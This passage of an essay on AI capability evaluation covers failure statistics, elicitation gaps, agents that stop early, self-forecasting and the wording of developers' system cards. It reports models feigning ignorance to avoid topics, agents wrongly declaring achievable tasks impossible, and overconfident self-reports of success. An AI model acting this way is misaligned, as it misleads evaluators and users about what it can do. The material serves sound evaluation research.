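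The audit doesn't show that any particular negative conclusion is false. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the experiments on newer models and warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A current model with every available tool might fail some of the same tests.

### What a run of failures rules out

Even with perfect elicitation, a model that sometimes succeeds can fail many times in a row by chance. If its success rate is p and its attempts are independent, the probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

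The higher the success rate, the less likely such a run is. We can therefore look for the success rate at which n straight failures would happen exactly 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the success rate. It is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failures in a row, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
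|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each condition. That is enough to estimate an average over a hundred tasks, but if a model fails one task all five times, its success rate on that task could still be as high as 45%. Wang and colleagues use the same bound, calculated for 128 failures, to get the limit of 0.023 that they call "statistical impossibility".

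The 95% means that if the true success rate were above the bound, a run of failures this long would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't follow that the evaluator should be 95% sure the rate is below the bound, because that also depends on what they had reason to believe before the test. If the previous version of the model succeeded half the time, a hundred straight failures may mean that the test is broken.

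Even a very low success rate can matter when someone makes many attempts. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. One success is enough for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked and loses nothing when one fails.

The same formula shows how many tests a reassuring claim requires. After 100 failures, the evaluators cannot exclude a success rate of 3%. But at that rate, an attacker who also makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The two figures match because the bound is by definition the rate at which 100 straight failures happen only 5% of the time. More generally, if the evaluators see n failures and an attacker will make m attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success could be as high as

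1 − 0.05^(m/n).

If the evaluators make ten times as many attempts as the attacker and all of them fail, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is still 26%. Bringing it down to 5% takes about 58 times as many attempts. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, that means about 5,800 failures in a row. At AISI's average price of $10 per attempt, this would cost around $58,000 for one task. Evaluators can't justify this much testing for most tasks, so a claim that nobody could succeed by persistence needs evidence other than a count of failures.

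### From failures to a credence

A manager usually wants to know how likely it is that the model has the ability. Evaluators can calculate this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a credence on new evidence, if they also specify their credence before the test and how often the model would succeed if it had the ability.

Suppose they start with even odds, a credence of 0.5 that the model is able to do the task, and think that an able model would succeed in 10% of attempts. An able model would then fail 20 times in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A model without the ability would certainly fail 20 times. After 20 failures, the credence that the model is able is

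(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.11.

The failures have lowered the evaluators' probability that the model can do the task from 0.5 to 0.11, and 50 failures would lower it to about 0.005. It therefore seems that evaluators could show inability by repeating the test.

This calculation, however, assumes that an able model would sometimes succeed under the test conditions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the elicitation hides the ability completely, for instance because the solution is long and the scaffold cuts off long outputs. An able model would then fail all 20 attempts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 0.39. Replacing 0.12 with this value in the formula gives a credence of 0.28.

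| Failures in a row | Credence that the model is able, if elicitation can't hide the ability | Credence that the model is able, if there is a 30% chance that elicitation hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.23 |

The last column never falls below 0.23, however many attempts the evaluators add. Further failures make it less and less plausible that the model is able and merely unlucky. But they do nothing against the possibility that it is able and the test hides this, because a model in that position would fail a million times too. The lowest possible credence is 0.3/(1 + 0.3). For other starting points, with a prior credence q and a chance h that elicitation hides the ability, it is

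qh / (qh + 1 − q).

If the prior credence that a model can do the task is 0.9, perhaps because a similar model can do it, the credence stays above 0.73 no matter how many times the model fails.

This is why better elicitation eventually matters more than more runs. Suppose that after 20 failures the evaluators have a credence of 0.28 that the model has the ability. Another 80 failures with the same set-up would lower it to 0.23. If they instead repaired the scaffold and improved the prompt, so that the chance of the set-up hiding the ability fell from 30% to 5%, 20 failures with the new set-up alone would give a credence of 0.14. Better elicitation may also raise the success rate of an able model, which would make each failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. Early in a test, more runs help more. After five failures, chance is still a good explanation, and 15 more failures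 with the original set-up would lower the credence further than the improved set-up would with only five.

A single genuine success at any point would have raised the credence to 1, because this simple version assumes that a model without the ability never succeeds. This assumption makes success and failure asymmetric as evidence.

The 30% is the weak point because evaluators have to judge it, and the measurements of the elicitation gap are their best guide. AISI found that 8% of its tasks were solved only after between 10 million and 50 million tokens, which suggests that an evaluator who stops at 10 million on similar tasks should put the chance at 8% or more. METR did not find any benefit from commercial scaffolds, which is a reason to choose a lower figure for a well-built set-up on software tasks. Neither result covers methods that nobody has tried yet.

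The assumed success rate also matters. If an able model would succeed in only 1% of attempts, 20 failures lower the credence from 0.5 to just 0.45, even with perfect elicitation. If it would succeed half the time, 20 failures almost rule out the ability. Evaluators therefore have to decide how reliable a model must be to count as able before they can interpret its failures.

### When attempts are not independent

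All of these formulas treat attempts as independent, but attempts at the same task usually share a prompt, a scaffold and a scoring program. Suppose that one prompt in 20 always leads the model to the solution and the other 19 never do, so its average success rate over randomly chosen prompts is 5%. An evaluator who picks one prompt at random and uses it 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing only failures. With 100 different prompts, that chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The evaluator could truthfully report 100 failures in both cases, but the upper bound of 3% makes sense only in the second, because the first is in effect a single attempt.

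Jo and Wilson warn that a model's errors tend to recur with the same wording, which suggests that real tests often resemble the first case. Changing the random seed varies the wording of a model's answers, but that may not be enough if every answer follows the same mistaken plan. It may also not be enough if the scaffold leads all agents to stop early at the same point.

An attacker's attempts may also depend on one another, which can make the 63% figure too high or too low. If an attacker repeats a prompt that can't work, 1,000 attempts are no better than one. But an attacker who learns from each failure and changes tactics can do better than the formula predicts, and so can a model that gets feedback within a long attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions added 9 points when the model got no feedback and 25 points when it learned whether each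 answer was right.

Faults in the test can make every attempt fail for the same reason. When METR compared its scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Rerunning those tasks would have produced more false failures and made the results look more certain. METR found the fault by reading transcripts from tasks on which the commercial tools did far worse than its own scaffolds.

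## When the AI system itself says a task is impossible

An attempt can also fail because the model stops early. Many agents (models that work through a task with tools) end their own runs, sometimes with a final message that the task is impossible. If an evaluator records this as a failure, the model has determined how long the test lasted.

### What "I can't" may mean

A model's "I can't do this" is as ambiguous as an evaluator's "cannot". It may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it is following a rule against the task, or only that it predicts it will fail.

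Researchers already distinguish some types of refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals, including those in public datasets for training chatbots, into "cannot" and "should not". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also separates refusals that cite the provider's rules from those that cite ethics, and notes that models' statements often don't match their behavior.

A refusal can look like an inability. *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists "feigned ignorance" among the ways a model avoids a subject. In one example, someone asks for the basic principles of evolution and the model replies that it is "drawing a blank".

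*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a harder case from a long conversation. When the user asked whether the model's behaviour served its provider's commercial interests, the model repeatedly cited a lack of information, yet it readily analysed other companies in a similar way. The user suspected a rule against criticising the provider. The model replied that it was "structurally impossible" for it to confirm such a rule from the inside, which may well be true. One conversation isn't enough to tell whether the cause was a rule, a habit from training or a real gap in the model's knowledge.

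Evaluators can test whether a claimed inability is really a refusal by giving the model two tasks that need the same skill, only one of which is forbidden. Suppose a model responds that it can't write a program that deletes a stranger's photographs, but writes one that deletes duplicates from the user's own folder. It evidently has most of the programming skill the first task needs, so its first answer was probably a refusal.

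Models also claim abilities they don't have. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) describes text-only assistants that claim to take physical action, such as "I'll contact the police", when they have no means of contacting anyone. The proposed explanation is that the model infers its abilities from its role, since a real person in that role would have a telephone. To find out what a model has the means to do, evaluators should therefore check its tools instead of asking it.

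### Agents that stop too early

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested what happens when evaluators don't accept a model's decision to stop. They used 41 software security tasks, each with 16 possible results, ranging from easy to hard, that a grading program can verify. They ran two models whose weights anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for up to 2,000 turns (model responses) per task.

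Under the usual rule, a run ends when the model responds without using a tool, for example to say that further progress is infeasible. Responses without tool use ended 97% of DeepSeek's runs and 93% of MiMo's.

The researchers then used a program to send a fixed message telling the model to keep working each time it stopped. When the conversation grew too long, the model summarised it and restarted from the summary, with its files intact. Across all 41 tasks, the average number of verified results per run rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. Among continued runs in which the model stopped at least once, about half produced a further result after the first stop.

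These gains soon shrank. DeepSeek added 1.57 results on average in turns 101 to 200, but only 0.04 in turns 501 to 600, when 42% of its responses were attempts to stop.

The summaries also carried the models' conclusions forward. In 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's, the model wrote in at least one summary that a result it had not achieved was impossible. The researchers used another language model to identify these statements and told it to ignore tentative ones, such as "seems impossible", and those saying that only one approach had failed. Two researchers checked 50 of its readings and, on average, rated 92% as correct.

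Some of these verdicts were wrong. In the cases that Kang and colleagues could compare, DeepSeek achieved 10.6% of the results it had called impossible earlier in the same run, and MiMo achieved 13.7%. The true error rates may be higher, because a result that a model never achieved may still have been achievable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already achieved the hardest result on 21 of the tasks. If DeepSeek called that result impossible on one of those tasks, it would be wrong about the task, even if it could never have achieved the result itself.

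For the same tasks and results, runs without such a verdict had higher success rates, at 21.8% for DeepSeek and 28.7% for MiMo. This is a correlation, and the verdict may be a symptom of failure, since a model that is already stuck may be more likely to write that a result is impossible. The counting also favours runs without a verdict, because it includes results achieved at any time in those runs but only results achieved after the verdict in the others.

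To see whether they could draw out more, Kang and colleagues made two changes to plain continuation:

- Restarts: the program restarted the model from a summary whenever at least 4 of its last 20 responses were attempts to stop.
- Rewording: the model had to record verdicts of impossibility in a separate list of "unproven conclusions". Instead of "X is impossible", it had to write "I have not yet found a way to achieve X", with a mention of the approaches it had tried.

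They compared the methods on the 21 tasks that Claude Mythos Preview had fully solved, with three runs per task. Coverage in the table is the share of the 16 results that a model achieved in at least one of its three runs, averaged over the tasks. Achieving the hardest result counts as achieving all 16. They tested the two changes separately only on DeepSeek.

| Method | DeepSeek: results per run | DeepSeek: coverage | MiMo: results per run | MiMo: coverage |
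|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops by itself | 3.51 | 25.3% | 4.10 | 32.4% |
| Plain continuation | 5.95 | 49.1% | 6.38 | 53.3% |
| Continuation with restarts only | 6.14 | 47.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Continuation with rewording only | 5.32 | 41.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Continuation with both changes | 6.65 | 51.8% | 7.62 | 67.0% |

With the rewording alone, DeepSeek produced 0.63 fewer results per run than under plain continuation. When the model also restarted often, the rewording added 0.51 results per run. This may be because the wording of a summary matters more when a model starts from summaries more often. DeepSeek restarted about 13 times per run with both changes, compared with three or four times under plain continuation. But these are small differences from a single model, and chance may explain part of them. When the researchers had DeepSeek summarise its work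 much earlier, it did slightly worse with both changes than under plain continuation (5.49 results against 5.68).

The evidence for continuing at all is much stronger. MiMo's coverage rose from 32.4% to 53.3% with continuation alone, and to 67.0% with both changes. Accepting a model's first stop is therefore one cause of the elicitation gap, and it is fairly cheap to remove. The average cost of a DeepSeek run rose from $0.21 to $2.82.

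### Inferring "no" from missing evidence

Rewording "there is no way" as "I found no way" replaces a claim about the task with a claim about the search so far. A model that concludes there is no way because it found none is treating the approaches it tried as if they were the only ones.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) tested a simpler version of this inference. In one example, the question is whether any paper in any track of a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the correct answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown. More generally, a missing item justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for everything the question asks about.

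The researchers built 2,500 pairs in which the question and listed facts stay the same and only the completeness of the evidence changes. They tested three fairly small models, first with a plain prompt and then with several others. One of these prompts explained the rule and told the model to prefer "unknown" when in doubt.

| Error | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
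| Wrong "no", plain prompt | 37.2% | 40.8% | 76.0% |
| Wrong "unknown", plain prompt | 21.6% | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| Wrong "no", cautious prompt | 13.0% | 12.1% | 31.0% |
| Wrong "unknown", cautious prompt | 30.6% | 21.7% | 6.8% |

The cautious prompt reduced one error and increased the other. Asking the models to reason step by step improved overall accuracy but did not reliably fix the worst cases, in which only the type of source implied that the evidence was incomplete. Under the four main prompts, no model correctly answered "unknown" in more than 28% of those cases. Min and colleagues found the same weakness with real conference proceedings.

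An agent's log of failed attempts is similar, because it rarely includes a note that other approaches exist. Larger models may handle such cases better, and reading a list of titles is very different from a long security task. Still, the test shows that models can make this error even when all the relevant evidence fits on a page.

### Models' forecasts of their own success

When a model stops because it expects to fail, its message is in effect a forecast, and researchers can check forecasts against results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines what such a forecast should predict. At step t, the model's stated confidence c should match the probability that the whole attempt will eventually succeed, given the history h up to that point:

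c_t ≈ P(success | h_t).

The target is eventual success because a long task usually has many valid routes, so there may be no single correct next step.

A model's forecasts of its own success are well calibrated if, for example, it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. They discriminate well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail. A model that forecasts its own average success rate for every task is perfectly calibrated overall, but its forecasts don't help predict which tasks it will complete.

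Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments:

- Short tasks. Before each of 1,140 programming tasks, a model estimated its chance of success. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most discriminated better than chance.
- Paid contracts. A model could accept or decline nine tasks in a row, gaining a dollar for a success and losing one for a failure. The researchers chose tasks so that it would succeed at about half. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures, though some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more contracts and earned more.
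- Long tasks. Models gave a new forecast after each tool call on 499 software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models tested only GPT-4o became much less so.

The researchers had to turn off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. They left it on for some models in the third experiment, but it brought no improvement.

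*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors on 100 harder software tasks. After each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the finished work was successful. These estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, which succeeded on 35% of the tasks, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%.

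It might seem that a forecast of failure from such an overconfident source deserves special trust, as when a boastful colleague admits that a job is too hard. The same study lets us put a limit on this. Across all models and ways of asking, 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%. For failed attempts, 62% of the forecasts were 70% or higher, so at most 38% can have been below 30%. A forecast below 30% was therefore at most about 3.5 times as common for failures as for successes. If an evaluator starts with even odds, such a forecast should raise their credence that the attempt will fail from 0.5 to at most

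0.38 / (0.38 + 0.11) ≈ 0.78.

That is useful evidence about one attempt, but it is far from showing that the model lacks the ability.

Doubts that arise during a run may be even less informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its runs to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. The forecasts fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so growing pessimism did not indicate failure. This matters for the messages Kang and colleagues studied, because a model usually declares a task impossible after struggling with it for some time.

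Kaddour and colleagues also told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its forecast. This made the forecasts less overconfident, but GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, which an evaluator could have achieved by subtracting a constant. Prompting a model to be more pessimistic can change its answers without improving its judgement, as can prompting it to prefer "unknown".

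No single correction would suit every model. The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment grew more confident as they worked, while Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident in another study. The studies used different tasks and methods, which may explain the contrast, and both predate the current models. An evaluator using a model's forecasts should therefore first measure how accurate they are for that model on similar tasks.

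Another approach is to predict success from the model's internal activity instead of from what it says about itself. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) recorded this activity when a model chose its actions, and trained a simple statistical classifier on it. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

### Impossible and improbable events

A model that predicts it will fail might classify success as impossible or only as unlikely. Researchers have studied whether language models can distinguish the two, mostly by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to different sentences.

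*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models released between 2018 and 2023. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent in favoring likely events over unlikely ones, such as a nanny tutoring a boy over a boy tutoring a nanny.

But the possible events in the first kind of comparison were also typical. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared impossible events with possible but odd ones. For example, a car might get a parking ticket from "the explorer", which is odd, or from "the brake", which is impossible but has more to do with cars. On pairs like this, every model they tested did no better than chance, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. They tested only base models, which have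 not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. All the impossible events involved an object doing something that requires a living being.

A sentence's probability may be a poor measure of what a model represents, because it also depends on which words tend to occur together. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, therefore examined the models' internal activity. They recorded it for pairs of sentences that differ only in category, such as one describing an improbable event and one describing an impossible event. The average difference in activity between the two categories gives a direction inside the model, and they classified new sentences by how far each one lay along it. In models with two billion or more parameters, this worked at least as well as using sentence probabilities, even on pairs designed to mislead. So a model can represent the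 distinction internally even when its sentence probabilities obscure it. The distinction between improbable and impossible was the last to appear as the models grew larger or trained for longer.

*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compared language models with people using 70 sets of phrases, such as chilling a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). On average, the probabilities from the neural language models put the four categories in the expected order. People agreed with the researchers' label for 63% of the impossible events and 83% of the inconceivable ones. But when a second group rated how likely the events were on a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were nearly the same, 5.0 for impossible events and 4.2 for inconceivable ones.

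This result bears on Nuyts's definition, which puts everything impossible at the bottom of a scale of likelihood. If people relied only on likelihood, they should not be able to separate two categories that they rate as equally unlikely. Hu and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because people might use some other graded scale. Participants also saw the label "nonsense" for the inconceivable events, so they may have been separating meaningful phrases from meaningless ones.

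Models seem to give the word "impossible" its strict meaning when they see it alone. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to translate words into percentages. The models put "impossible" at about 0% with almost no variation, while "possible" averaged about 51% and varied the most. The study didn't include DeepSeek or MiMo, but if those two read the word the same way, they gave a probability of about zero to results they went on to achieve more than a tenth of the time.

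### How to record a system's "impossible"

When a model says a task is impossible, the evaluator should record the statement as an event in the run, separate from the evaluation's finding. The record should include the model's exact words, the turn when it said them, the remaining budget, what the model had tried and the reason it gave. The reason is often the most useful part because the evaluator can check it.

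| What the statement may mean | How to check | What the evaluator can record if the check supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A file, tool or other necessary means is missing | Look for it | Impossibility under these conditions, based on the evaluator's inspection |
| The model lacks the skill | Continue and restart the run, and improve the set-up | Inability under stated conditions, based on the failures |
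| A rule or trained habit prevents an attempt | Set a permitted task that needs the same skill | A refusal, with no conclusion about inability |
| The model expects to fail | Compare its earlier forecasts with its results | A forecast, with the model's record of accuracy |

Suppose a model in the customer-list test stops at turn 140 of 2,000 and reports that the task is impossible because the list isn't there. If the evaluators look and find no list, they can call the task impossible based on their own check. If the list is there, they should record that the model stopped after 140 turns for a mistaken reason, then tell it to continue.

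Evaluators should also report the success rate with and without a person prompting the model to continue after it says a task is impossible. The rate without prompting applies to a shopkeeper who leaves the model to work overnight, while the rate with prompting applies to a thief who is watching the screen and can type "keep going" when the model stops.

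## How developers' reports word their conclusions

Companies that develop the most advanced models publish their main findings in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and risks. The most important sentences in a card usually place the model above or below a capability threshold in the company's safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

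In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. The company had not determined that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but said that "clearly ruling out" this risk was no longer possible. This statement is about the evidence. It doesn't fit any of the five kinds of claim, from impossibility to low credence, because Anthropic did not say whether the model had the ability or how probable that was.

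Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 to put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, says that if a model passes a threshold but the necessary safeguards are already in place, the company "may spend less time discussing" whether the model has crossed it. This is sensible for the decision about safeguards, which would be the same either way. But readers learn less about what the model can do, which still matters if the safeguards fail or someone steals the weights.

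### One finding, several wordings

CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, concerns significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic words its finding in three ways in the Mythos 5.1 card. In the executive summary, it writes "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Later, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" less capable models as passing. After the test results, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

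The first wording is a claim about the model, the second describes what the evidence leaves open, and the third describes a decision. The decision is the same under all three, but a reader who reads only the summary will think Anthropic has established that the model has an ability when it has only assumed so.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same discrepancy. In the introduction to the results, OpenAI says it "determined" that GPT-6 Astra reaches its High level for biology and chemistry, which covers helping novices with known threats. In the detailed section, it reports that the model exceeded "indicative" thresholds on three of four tests and should therefore be "precautionarily treated as High". It adds that further laboratory studies might change this.

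Astra exceeds the threshold on one of those three tests only because of how OpenAI counts refusals. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% if refusals and evasive answers count as correct. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and 6 errors. Leaving the refusals and evasive answers out, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold. If OpenAI had reported that Astra fell short of the experts, it would have mistaken a low success rate for an inability.

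### "Does not cross"

Anthropic's wording is firmer for the higher threshold, CB-2. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic has "determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold" because, it says, the model has weaknesses which, "in our estimation, prevent the model from functionally substituting for scarce talent". Anthropic adds in the summary that it holds this judgement "with some uncertainty".

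This is an inability claim with an unquantified credence. "Some uncertainty" could mean a credence of 0.95 or 0.7 that the model lacks the ability, and for a weapon of this kind the difference is large.

The automated tests did not show that the model lacks the ability. In one test, the solver receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others, and designs new ones to score as highly as possible. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matches the best of them, but treats such tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the ability to design novel sequences, so a high score alone doesn't put a model over the threshold.

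The finding therefore rests mainly on the judgement of people who worked with the model. Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with it and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Reviewers also reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, presented overoptimistic plans until someone challenged them, and made mistakes only a specialist would notice.

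Another exercise gave less reassuring results. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the non-specialists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario, though the specialists still noticed technical details that the model missed. Five teams are too few to settle much, but the exercise comes close to testing whether a model can stand in for a specialist, which is what CB-2 is about.

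Anthropic also reports that better prompts and tools reduced some of the model's weaknesses, but that the lack of new ideas remained "even with persistent effort". This evidence about elicitation supports the inability claim better than a list of failures would. But the experts mostly used an earlier version without safety training, in which Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced. The company says this modestly lowers its confidence.

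### An outside review of the finding

An outside review of the public evidence reports that Anthropic concluded Mythos 5.1 was "unable" to meet CB-2, and then agrees that the model is "unlikely" to cross the threshold. The card's finding uses neither word. "Unable" drops Anthropic's uncertainty, while "unlikely" turns the finding into a claim that the probability is low. If someone later showed that the model could do the work of a leading specialist, "unable" would have been false, but "unlikely" could still have been a reasonable judgement on the evidence.

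The reviewers' main criticism is that the finding depends on very few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three for chemical weapons. This is a serious weakness because those three disagreed sharply. One gave the lowest possible rating and the other two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, so a different choice of experts could easily have changed the result.

The reviewers' second criticism concerns the computing budget in the RNA task. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had 2 to 10 times more resources, but those prices imply 6 to 15 times more per attempt.

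The review does not mention that Anthropic also ran the task with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens, and eight earlier attempts by another model, with their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in that version. This supports the reviewers' suspicion that the first budget was too small, although the earlier attempts may have helped more than the extra tokens. But the criticism has little bearing on CB-2, because the model already matched the best people on this task and Anthropic still didn't count that as crossing the threshold. More tokens in the expert exercises would be a better test of the finding.

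The reviewers also object that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the non-public evidence on chemical and biological risks, though it had disclosed such assessments for some other risks. Independent assessment matters more when a finding depends on judgement than when it depends on scores that others can reproduce.

Anthropic nevertheless restricts access to help with sensitive biology more tightly for Mythos 5.1 than for weaker models. The finding that the model doesn't cross CB-2 therefore affected the safeguards less than a reader might expect.

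### Degrees of "unlikely"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a series of claims about the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and expresses its confidence in each claim in words. The first claim is that Anthropic's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which assigns a low probability to the models having an ability. "Unlikely to act covertly" could have described a propensity instead, but "unlikely to have" avoids this ambiguity because a model either has an ability or lacks it.

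Anthropic also claims in the report that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims that it grades only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". That can be good reasoning, since several independent pieces of evidence may together justify more confidence than any one of them, but it works less well if they share a weakness. The report lists one possible weakness, which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

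A change in the evaluators' confidence can also look like a change in the model. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The company attributes the change to its own increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader who compared only the ratings might conclude that the new model is more dangerous.

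### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's statements about Astra show how a claim about evidence became a claim about a model in less than a month. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

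- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened (well-protected) critical systems and develop working attacks on them, at every level of severity.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

The evidence in August consisted of expert assessments and a few days of internal test results. OpenAI called its evaluations preliminary and said it was announcing the result because the public and security researchers should know about a possible shift in capabilities. In response to the result, the company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

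By 1 September, OpenAI had changed its wording. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The evidence behind the change came progressively closer to what the threshold describes.

Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. The score was weak evidence of how Astra would do with unknown flaws, because it may have read about the known ones in training. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

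OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent V8 flaws. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Finally, OpenAI's experts gave Astra real, hardened products to attack in a laboratory. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or direct its research. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the released version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. If the experts had stopped after the first break-in, they would have shown only that Astra could break into a weaker browser than the one people use.

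These successes are strong evidence that Astra can do the kind of work the first condition describes. But the condition requires success against many hardened systems, and the experts' assessment covered a browser and an operating system. Irregular also tested the model, which solved 86 of 226 challenges with real software and hardware, including attacks on browsers and mobile phones. Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

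OpenAI's successes still count despite these failures. Irregular may have used a stricter standard for "fully hardened", and OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. Still, concluding that Astra can attack "many" such systems goes beyond what the experts saw it do, so "we believe" was fair wording. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, dropped the qualification and stated that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". The cybersecurity section of the full card, published the same day as the overview, still has "we believe".

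Later evidence bears on the second condition. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), AISI tested whether models could mount new attacks on a hardened corporate network. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed them all. A score of "11 out of 12" would be misleading, because the missing success is not evidence about the model's ability.

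### "Does not need to be treated as Critical"

OpenAI also has a Critical level for biology, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The company ran four tests of the ability to predict how biological systems behave and set a provisional threshold for each. The table gives Astra's best result on each test, counting results from a version trained not to refuse.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Threshold |
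|---|---|---|
| How well modified virus shells package their contents | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
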